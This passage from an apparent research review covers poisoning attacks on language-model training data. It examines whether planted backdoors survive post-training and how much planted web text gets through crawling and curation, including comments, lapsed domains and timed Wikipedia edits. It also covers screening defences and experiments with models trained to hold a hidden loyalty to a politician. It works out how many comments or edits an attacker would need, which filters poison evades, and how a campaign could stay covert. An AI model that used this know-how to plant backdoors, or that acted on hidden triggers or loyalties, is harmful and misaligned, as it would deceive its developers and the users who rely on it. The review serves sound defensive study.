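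Souly and colleagues got a clearer result in an appendix by training directly against the planted behaviour. They took the Pythia model with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training that teaches a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate on single responses fell almost to zero, whether or not they gave the model general instruction training first. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to reduce the rate to below 30%. The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been easier to remove because the researchers had planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which probably changes relatively few weights.

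### Why the results differ

A trigger could protect a backdoor in post-training, as it seems to in pretraining, because clean data hardly ever contains the trigger, whereas a general brand preference can affect any conversation about the product. This would explain why Hu and colleagues' command lasted and Graf and colleagues' preferences did not. But it does not fit Zhang and colleagues' results, because their planted preferences had no trigger and outlasted both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while their jailbreaking backdoor had a trigger and failed. Graf and colleagues reused three of Zhang and colleagues' brand pairs and, like them, compared the probabilities of competing answers, so the goal and the measure cannot easily explain why the two studies disagree.

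The overlap between post-training and the planted behaviour explains more of the failures. Safety training consists largely of refusing harmful requests, which is what a jailbreaking backdoor has to overcome. Souly and colleagues' German questions also trained the model against switching language. In both cases the clean data never contained the trigger but still weakened the payload. If this is right, a payload that developers already train against will be harder to preserve than one they have no reason to think about. But overlap cannot explain every result. The gibberish backdoor survived even though every clean example trains a model to write sensibly. General chat data presumably contains few comparisons of Citroën with Renault, yet the preference for Citroën faded.

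The amount of poison probably matters less here. At 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on roughly 52 million poisoned tokens and Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 100 million, which is not a big difference. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, increasing the dose a hundredfold, from the lowest to the highest, raised the effect left in the largest model after fine-tuning only from 2.3 points to 2.6.

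Model size doesn't settle the matter either, because the two ranges overlap. In Hu and colleagues' models, success with the natural trigger rose from 13% to 52% between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, while in Graf and colleagues' models the brand preferences had almost disappeared by 709 million. But the two groups scaled their training differently. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per weight at every size. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The extra clean text per weight may have weakened the backdoor in the small models and so exaggerated the large models' relative vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues also used 100 billion tokens throughout, and found a clear increase with size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts. It would be risky to assume that a frontier model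 is more vulnerable because a model with 4 billion weights was.

Differences in measurement explain some of the contrast. A clean model never produces Hu and colleagues' command, so even a rate of 0.07% is detectable. Clean models pick the attacker's brand about half the time, so a small surviving preference is hard to distinguish from random variation. Judged on single responses, the rare string's 1.8% is not clearly a stronger effect than Graf and colleagues' 2.6 points, but no choice of metric explains the natural trigger's 51%.

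Some of the apparent fading could also come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so the preference may not have fully carried over to the new format. In their largest model, poison without any speaker labels had no positive effect after fine-tuning, while poison formatted as questions and answers or as a chat still shifted the results by 2 to 3 points.

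The preferences may also have faded because the poison lacked variety. Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each experiment from only 40 short passages, so the largest model must have been trained on each one thousands of times at the highest dose. It may have memorised the wording without acquiring a preference it could apply in conversation. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents, and Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions for each of 100 comparisons. The lack of variety and the change of format together seem the most plausible explanation for the fading, but no experiment has tested either factor separately.

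### An experiment that could settle it

None of these pipelines included mid-training, and Hu and colleagues list its effect as an open question. A clean mid-training stage might remove a backdoor introduced during pretraining. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, each tenfold increase in the number of steps lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same amount. Beam's mid-training was only 4% as long as its pretraining. That might be too little to matter, but the mid-training data was much closer to the tasks the finished model performs.

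Poison that enters during mid-training could be more durable than poison confined to fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of a model with 32 billion weights, both trained to show less self-interested misbehaviour. One learned this from fine-tuning alone, while the other first trained on relevant documents in mid-training. Further fine-tuning on unrelated examples erased as much as 88% of the effect in the version without mid-training, but at most 39% in the version with it. Each figure comes from one run, and the behaviour was benign and had no trigger. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining and mid-training on invented documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more.

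A decisive experiment would plant three behaviours in otherwise identical models: a command with a trigger, a brand preference with the same trigger, and the same brand preference without one. The researchers would use the same number of equally varied documents for each behaviour. They would give some copies of each poisoned model clean mid-training and leave others without it. They would also add the same poison to clean pretrained models during mid-training. Some copies would then get post-training that covers the planted behaviour and others would not. To separate forgetting from a change of format, the researchers would teach all the models the chat format before the first test, and measure both probabilities and sampled responses after every stage.

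With three model sizes and three repeats, this would take 36 pretraining runs, 27 poisoned and 9 clean. At the speeds Hu and colleagues report, they would use about 34,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of the chip time for pretraining Beam. If the triggered preference lasted and the untriggered one faded, that would indicate that the trigger protects a backdoor. If both lasted until post-training covered them, whether post-training covers a preference would matter more than whether the preference has a trigger. If clean mid-training erased all three, an outside actor would have to get poison into the smaller, more selective datasets that developers use late in training.

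## Measurements of how much poison survives web crawling and data curation

In the training experiments, researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. An outside actor would have to plant it somewhere public and wait for a developer to collect it. How much they must plant depends on the inclusion probability, which is the chance that planted text ends up in the training data. The most complete estimate so far, by Graf and colleagues, is about 0.13% per web page for planted comments. In tests of curation alone, the share of poison that survived ranged from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the type of text and the filters.

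### Lapsed websites and timed Wikipedia edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to show how an outsider could do this to datasets collected from across the web. They studied ten image datasets whose publishers distributed lists of links instead of images. Each user downloaded the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images from them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images.

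To find out whether people still used these lists, the researchers bought some of the lapsed addresses and recorded the requests that arrived. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted the model to misidentify, they replaced a thousand images in the copy. The model misidentified 60% of those pictures as intended. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

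The other attack, on Wikipedia, matters more for language models. Developers usually train on official copies of the encyclopedia instead of crawling the site. In 2022, the software that made these copies went through the articles on a schedule outsiders could predict. A false statement added just before its article was copied would stay in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer editor removed it from the live page an hour later.

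Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would have got into a copy of it. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a copy would take about 3,800 edits. They assumed only one attempt per article, which understates what a persistent attacker could do. But they did not account for limits on rapid editing or bans on suspicious accounts, and they doubted that a real attacker would reach 6.5%. Their estimates were higher than the English one for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied.

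After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a digital fingerprint of every image, which makes it possible to detect whether an image has changed. The most popular download program now has an option to check these fingerprints. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each copy until editors had reviewed it, but they do not report that Wikipedia did either.

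Fingerprint checks reject some harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints. Fingerprints also don't solve the problem for Common Crawl, because they can only confirm that a page hasn't changed since someone approved it, and nobody approves the pages in Common Crawl.

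### What each curation step does to planted text

Developers designed the routine steps of data curation to save computing time and improve their models, not to catch an adversary. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code, gives an unusually complete account of these steps in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on models with up to 32 billion weights. The table shows how many web documents were left after each step.

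| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Poison can be lost during crawling, before any curation. Many websites refuse crawlers, and a crawler records only what is on a page when it visits. If a site owner deletes a planted comment before then, the comment never enters the data.

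Text extraction then separates the main text of a page from its menus, advertisements and other clutter. It can remove a planted comment while keeping the article above it. Developers use different extraction programs, so the same comment might survive at one company but not another. Reflection AI wrote its own program because the open ones often damaged mathematics and code.

Rule-based filters drop pages that are too short or too long, contain too much repetition or too many symbols, or come from blocked websites. A language filter removes text in languages the developer does not want. Together, these filters removed 84.6% of the pages in the Allen Institute's collection. They would probably remove a page of gibberish but might keep fluent propaganda.

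Exact deduplication removes identical documents, which are extremely common on the web. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that this step reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Fuzzy deduplication looks for documents that share most of their wording. An attacker who posted the same page on a thousand websites could end up with a single copy in the dataset. But if the attacker posted the same comment under a thousand different articles, each page would count as a different document. The Allen Institute's last step is a more serious obstacle to copied poison because it removes long passages that recur anywhere in the collection. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that paraphrases and near-copies remain even after aggressive deduplication.

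Quality classifiers are small models that score each document by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good. Reflection AI kept the top 45% of the general English web text that reached this stage. Across all the steps after exact deduplication, 6.6% of its general English text survived, compared with 33% of its science and engineering text and 35% of its mathematics. Whether a planted passage survives may therefore depend more on the page around it than on the passage itself.

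Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. This can erase a planted trigger, but the original text may still be in the training data. In the standard set-up of *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), half of the training text was rewritten and half was original.

The final step is mixing, in which developers decide how often the model will train on each kind of text. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute repeated its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times and left out many low-scoring ones. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a similar policy of training several times on the best text and on rewritten text, while leaving out large pools of medium-quality text. Poison that gets through every filter may therefore be left out at this step or repeated up to seven times.

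Wikipedia avoids most of these filters because developers trust it. The Allen Institute only stripped the formatting and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer. It then used about two thirds of the Wikipedia text it had, which made up 0.04% of the final mixture.

### Following planted comments through a pipeline

Graf and colleagues chose comment sections as a way to reach many ordinary websites, because strangers can add text there to pages they don't own. They simulated the attack because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection and replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers that praised a brand and averaged 37.5 words. Planted preferences of this kind mostly faded when the team fine-tuned its own models. The researchers then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters that the Allen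 Institute had used.

| Step | Share that passed | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Of the comments that survived extraction, 5.5% passed all three filters. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the rates measured at each step multiply to 0.13%, or about one page in 750.

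The poison had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% when they inserted their own. This is not surprising, since the filters score whole documents and a short comment is a small part of most pages. Much of the loss was also unrelated to quality, as the English filter alone removed three fifths of the pages that reached it.

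Rewriting had a much larger effect, but only on some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted four types of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase the pages paragraph by paragraph. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. In poison meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. A model can't learn the backdoor from a document that has lost its trigger. The triggers were artificial strings, so one made of ordinary words might survive more often.

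Advertisements proved unworkable as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents a crawler could not read as part of the page. None of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.

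In some ways, the 0.13% figure overstates what an attacker could achieve. Not every page with a comment section accepts comments from strangers. In a separate sample, Graf and colleagues found that 23% of pages with comments allowed people to post without an account. They also assumed in their simulation that no spam filter or moderator removed the comment, and that the crawler revisited the page while the comment was still there.

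In another way the figure understates an attacker's chances, because it counts the 96.6% of pages with no comment section as failed attempts. An attacker would skip those pages. A comment that had been posted and crawled had about a 4% chance of reaching the training data (71.9% × 5.5%).

### How much an attacker would have to post

The number of pages an attacker must try is the number of poisoned documents they want divided by the inclusion probability. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, that is 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages, and for 2,500 documents it is about 1.9 million. Most of these pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post just over 6,000 comments in the first case and 60,000 in the second. If they used only pages that accept comments without an account, they would have to search more than 800,000 pages to place the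 6,000 comments in the first case.

Graf and colleagues think automated posting could easily achieve this. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all the Wikipedia documents in the Allen Institute's data, although an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the archive to reach that number.

The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look stronger than the evidence supports, however. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of poison, whereas a 37.5-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens at the bottom of somebody else's article. No one has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' payload was also gibberish. Graf and colleagues did not test gibberish against the filters, and rewriting almost always destroyed it.

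A more useful backdoor would take far more work. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 short documents to plant a harmful command reliably. At a survival rate of 4%, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments.

Whether a campaign would stay covert depends mainly on its size. Six thousand comments spread over thousands of websites could easily pass for ordinary spam, since each site owner would see only one or two. Thirteen million would be much harder to hide, especially from companies that filter spam for many websites. Editing Wikipedia is riskier still, because the site publicly records every edit and who made it, and 3,800 edits introducing the same odd phrase would stand out.

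Poison is harder to keep hidden permanently than until the model's release. Common Crawl is public and keeps its old collections, so the evidence would remain there after the original comments were gone. Someone could search those collections for a trigger, but only if they already suspected a particular one, and poison with varied wording has no single text to search for.

### Poison that people have already put online

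Some opponents of AI have tried to mislead the crawlers that collect training data, which provides a rare test outside the laboratory. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) traced the output of several such projects. One is a service that generates plausible prose and code containing deliberate errors. Others are "tarpits", mazes of automatically generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. None of this text contains a backdoor, so the study concerns only how far planted text can get through crawling and curation.

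The researchers found eight websites that Reddit users had identified as serving such text. Common Crawl's monthly collections from January to June 2026 contained it from only three of them, all run by the tools' own developers, for a total of 564 distinct documents. Text from the other five was missing for ordinary reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only in a full browser.

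At least one tarpit page ended up in a finished dataset. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl. The collections they searched had captured 36 pages from one of the tarpits, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. When the researchers ran archived pages from the same tarpit through their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, or about one in 33. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that such simulations are realistic.

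The share of misleading prose that survived could vary widely between filters. The table shows this share for reconstructions of three published pipelines. Genuine technical documentation is the fairest comparison because most of the misleading prose imitates it.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misleading prose | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
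| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

When filters removed the misleading prose, they did so because of its format, not because it was false. DCLM-baseline was the strictest filter, but it also rejected almost everything else. Its quality classifier, used on its own, passed 42.6% of the misleading prose but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

Filtering was even less effective against misleading code. The researchers ran the code through the filters for StarCoder2, an open programming model, and 93.6% survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the misleading code contained errors, both before and after filtering. The test assumed that the code was already in a public repository. Code made up more than a third of Beam's pretraining tokens, so weak code filtering could matter a lot.

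The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks that had worked on models. In every comparison, its survival rate was within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the same text without the poison. Routine curation therefore protects a developer mainly by discarding most of the collected text, and it offers little protection against poison that resembles the text the developer wants to keep.

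### What may differ at a frontier developer

All these survival rates come from published pipelines, and the leading companies keep theirs private. Reflection AI's results suggest that private pipelines could differ greatly from published ones. It compared quality classifiers on a small set of hand-picked documents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect agreement with human judgement. Two widely used open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and its own scored 0.91. An attacker who practised on the open classifiers would learn little about which pages Reflection AI would keep.

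Private filters are not necessarily stricter than FineWeb's. Reflection AI found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it chose to keep, so it wrote looser rules for those subjects. Poison disguised as technical documentation might be more likely to survive Reflection's filters than FineWeb's.

Other developers have added curation steps that Graf and colleagues did not test. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using one language model to remove unwanted lines from web pages, which could delete a planted comment and keep the rest of the page. It describes using another to score documents for qualities including factual accuracy and safety, which might lead to a page being rejected for a false claim. That paper gives no figures for how well either step would work against deliberate poison.

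Attackers can't poison licensed text by posting public comments, but the share of licensed text in leading AI companies' training data is unknown. Including it does little to stop a backdoor if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

Repetition could greatly reduce the number of poisoned pages an attacker needs. If the model trained on each poisoned page seven times, as the Allen Institute allowed for its best web text, 36 pages would provide as many exposures as 250 pages seen once. It is uncertain whether a model learns a backdoor as well from repeated pages as from new ones.

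A developer that reuses a public dataset may inherit any poison its makers missed. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 400 billion tokens from four public sources, including part of FineWeb. Its developers relied on the filtering the datasets' makers had done and added no deduplication of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic use public datasets too, though they may well filter them again. Public datasets also make it easier for an attacker to check whether a planted page got in, because anyone can search them, whereas outsiders can't see which web pages a frontier company kept.

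## Tests of screening aimed at finding poisoned data

Routine curation discards most web text without checking whether anyone planted it, but a developer can also search for poison deliberately. Screening a whole corpus with a small model costs little compared with a frontier run. In experiments, screens easily caught crude poison but missed nearly all of one subtle kind, which an outside actor would struggle to use. The harder problem is that poisoned documents can be very rare. If there are only a few hundred among ten billion, even a very accurate screen can flag so many clean documents by mistake that the poisoned ones are hard to pick out.

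### Ways of looking for poison

A language-model reviewer reads each document and judges whether someone wrote it to influence a model. It can respond to meaning as well as wording, but it sometimes judges badly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in deliberately misleading text and code, using the same written criteria as three human annotators. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the humans was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

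Anomaly filters look for statistically unusual text, such as words that are far more common than in a clean reference collection, or passages with high perplexity. They are suited to catching gibberish and strange strings, but Hu and colleagues expect them to work poorly on poison like their own, which stated a false rule in ordinary prose.

Provenance records list where each document came from and which training runs used it. Forethought proposes tamper-proof records of all training data, which a company could use to filter the data before training or to guide audits afterwards. Although these records can't prove that a web page is trustworthy, they can show, for example, that fifty suspicious pages came from the same website or first appeared in the same week.

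Comparing successive snapshots of a page would pick out text that somebody added long after the page went up, for example after buying a lapsed domain name. Common Crawl's past crawls make this possible for any page it has captured more than once. But legitimate pages also change often, and a new page has no earlier version to compare. There seems to be no published test of this method against poisoned text.

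Attribution methods trace a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed most to it. They estimate how the behaviour would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three such methods on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that had picked up a preference for an animal from their training data. When the 3-billion-parameter model preferred dogs, the best method's top-ranked 30% of examples were enough to reproduce the whole effect. The rankings were much less informative for elephants, and in the largest model, ranking whole examples was useless for every animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

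Attribution also requires the developer to have already noticed the behaviour. Calculating a document's influence takes roughly as much computation as training on it once, so a developer would more likely use attribution on a suspicious subset than on a whole corpus.

### The cost of reading everything

Running a model over text takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A reviewer with 1 billion weights that read all 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in Beam's pretraining pool would therefore need

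2 × 10⁹ × 13.7 × 10¹² ≈ 2.7 × 10²² operations.

If a modern chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the screening would take about 7,600 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the chip time for Beam's pretraining. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $38,000. The cost is proportional to the size of the reviewer, so screening with an 8-billion-weight reviewer would cost about $300,000, and with a 100-billion-weight one about $3.8 million. Screening the 111 trillion tokens that Reflection AI had before most of its filtering would cost eight times as much at each size.

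Anthropic has scanned an entire pretraining corpus in this way, though for harmful content rather than poison. Its best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Anthropic used a small fine-tuned model instead. The small model was nearly as accurate on synthetic test data, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.96 for the large one. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But poison may be harder to recognise than openly harmful text.

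### What screens caught and missed

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on subtle poison that comes closest to an outsider's position, reported in *Winter Soldier*. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch and poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data, so searching the data for the planted behaviour would have found nothing.

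A publicly available quality classifier, however, rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also have caught the poisoned texts, but they don't report how ordinary text scored, so it is unclear how many clean pages that filter would have removed. They did not try to disguise the poison. They put it directly into the dataset, and to write it they needed the target model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a similar model of their own.

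Draganov and colleagues ran the most thorough test of screening, using fine-tuning data. Their attack, Phantom Transfer, used ordinary-looking answers from a model instructed to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom. They compared it with cruder attacks and with two datasets from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). In that paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow, apparently harmless facts, which changed the models' behaviour much more broadly. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns the trigger and the payload by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that two kinds of screen caught.

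| Data | What the defender knew | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a conspicuous trigger word | Nothing specific | 100% | 100% |
| Betley and colleagues, facts about Hitler | The attack and its target | 100% | 100% |
| Betley and colleagues, Israeli dishes | The attack and its target | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | Nothing specific | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
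| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | The attack and its target | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The versions of these screens that were given no specific information wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out Phantom Transfer. Seven other defences also failed to stop it reliably. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the planted preference but seldom removed it, and a classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one subject out of four. A real defender would not know the target in advance, so the good results on Betley and colleagues' data are less reassuring than they look.

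Phantom Transfer built on *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists picked up the trait, even though the researchers had removed everything except numbers, leaving no mention of owls for a reviewer to find. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary sentences and concluded that filtering by content was insufficient, although tracking where data came from and testing the teacher might still help. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a backdoor in the same way, but found the effect sensitive to the exact set-up.

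One defence has worked without the defender knowing the trait in advance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tuned copies of the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and recorded how each dataset changed the weights. The changes caused by skills varied between datasets, while those caused by the teacher's trait stayed much the same. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, then S⁻¹Δ̄ reduces the variable parts and leaves a direction close to the trait. When the researchers amplified the change in that direction, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. The method always produces some direction, so a person still has to check whether it corresponds to a real trait.

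A developer might also test a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour. Work by Clarke and colleagues on diluted poison shows how this could give false reassurance. In one experiment, they trained a model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading, with a prompt that encouraged this. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, not far above the 4.3% before this training. When only a fifth of the data consisted of these examples and the rest consisted of similar clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. A safer test would mix the suspicious batch with clean data of the same kind before training.

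*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, although the model that wrote the data could test its attempts against the screen.

### Which results apply to an outsider

Subliminal learning is the least useful of these to someone who can only publish text. It generally requires a teacher that shares the student's starting weights, and a frontier model's pretraining starts from new random weights. By the time the model has weights worth copying, they are inside the developer's network. The exception is a developer that builds on a model whose weights are already public.

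Even then, the effect may not last. Fine-tuning experiments often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, as they are in pretraining. The effect also depended on the prompt. A model trained to like wolves named them in up to 50% of answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only about 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% before training. Clarke and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, but in most of those runs it vanished as training went on.

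Phantom Transfer doesn't need a teacher model related to the model being trained, and it worked across several companies' models. But the poisoned data normally made up the entire fine-tuning dataset, or half of it in the backdoor version, and the strength of the attack depended on that share. A corrupt data vendor or the author of a popular public dataset could realistically supply that much of a dataset, but someone scattering pages across the web could not.

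The datasets from Betley and colleagues contain ordinary facts that anyone could publish, but the poison was again a large part of the fine-tuning data. In one case, 90 examples mixed with 3,000 harmless ones, about 3% of the total, gave the model a persona that appeared only with a trigger. In pretraining, a few hundred such pages would compete with everything else on the web about the same subject.

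The advantage of dilution probably doesn't extend to web pages either. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they found that adding clean data began to weaken the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. Several hundred poisoned pages spread through a frontier run would average far less than one per batch.

The attack in *Winter Soldier* worked in pretraining, and its poison carried over between models of different sizes. It requires the target model's tokenizer, which an outsider might have because some companies publish theirs. But a simple quality filter stopped the attack.

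The most realistic threat from an outsider is therefore the plainer kind of poison described earlier, such as false statements in normal prose or planted comments. Anomaly filters may well miss it. A language-model reviewer has a better chance of catching it, because if a page connects an odd phrase to a computer command, that connection has to appear somewhere in the text. Forethought suggests that companies restrict knowledge of how their filters work, so that attackers can't practise against them.

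### A few hundred documents among ten billion

A screen's usefulness depends on its false-positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, about as many as the Allen Institute had left after filtering, and 250 of them are poisoned. A screen that catches all 250 and wrongly flags one clean document in 100,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms, so about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work.

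A frontier developer could afford that, but published screens have had much higher false-positive rates. Draganov and colleagues measured a rate of 3.6% for their word-frequency filter, which would produce 360 million false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for finding poison in captioned images, removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a mixed-source one. Showing that a screen does better is also laborious. To be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would have to run it on about 300,000 clean documents without a false alarm.

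False alarms matter less if the developer deletes whatever the screen flags, since developers already discard most web text. But the screen then has to catch nearly all the poison, as Hu and colleagues point out. If it removes 90%, an attacker can compensate by planting ten times as much, and if it removes 99%, a hundred times as much. At the survival rate for planted comments given in the previous section, getting 250 past a screen that removes 99% would take over 600,000 comments instead of 6,000, which would be much harder to hide. However, if the screen misses one style of poison entirely, an attacker who uses that style needs no extra documents.

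A screen can be less sensitive when it is used for investigation. One that catches only 1% of poisoned documents still has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the 250 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), if its misses are independent. Somebody then has to recognise that document among the 100,000 false alarms. A larger model could reread all the flagged documents at little expense, and if it mistakenly kept one in 1,000 of the clean ones, people would have only about 100 clean documents to check. In practice the two models would probably share some of their mistakes, so more clean documents could remain.

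Random sampling cannot replace targeted screening. A sample of a million documents would have only a 2.5% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling and manual inspection become less effective as datasets grow.

A single true detection is enough to start an investigation if a reviewer can tell that the document was planted and it contains something to search for. For example, if a travel article praised marmalade after every mention of a nonexistent village, searching for the village's name would find the other poisoned documents within minutes. If the poison were more varied, investigators would have to use provenance records to find pages from the same source or date. If training had already finished, they could test the model with the suspected trigger, which is far easier than searching for an unknown one. A page that was merely odd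 would not justify an investigation, because the web is full of spam, jokes and fiction that were not written to influence a model.

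## Experiments with models trained to hold a hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty requires much more of a model than a fixed backdoor does. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, points out that the model has to identify its principal and what they want, recognise a chance to help them, weigh the risk of discovery and decide what to do. So far researchers have built only limited loyalties, by fine-tuning small models directly. In the main experiment, teaching a loyalty took tens of thousands of examples, compared with fewer than a thousand for a fixed trigger.

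### Two kinds of breadth

Forethought describes loyalties using two scales from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026). Activation breadth ranges from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to any situation the model classifies as suitable. Action breadth ranges from one response fixed in advance to whatever the model predicts will help most.

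| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow condition | Souly and colleagues' gibberish; Hu and colleagues' harmful command | A model that acts normally until it meets a code phrase, then helps its principal however it can |
| Broad condition | Draganov and colleagues' general liking for the United Kingdom | A model that looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation |

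Most published experiments belong in the left-hand column. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) is most concerned about loyalties at the broad end of either scale. Nobody knows whether current methods could produce a model whose loyalty is broad on both.

### Training models to favour a politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They wanted each model to encourage users who were ready to commit violence or sabotage for one particular politician, and to act as a normal assistant with everyone else. This went a little beyond a fixed backdoor because the model had to judge a user's intentions from the conversation, but the researchers had still decided in advance what kind of help it should give.

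The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In about 65% of them, the assistant encouraged an extremist who supported the politician. In the rest, it refused because the user either had no extreme intentions or supported someone else.

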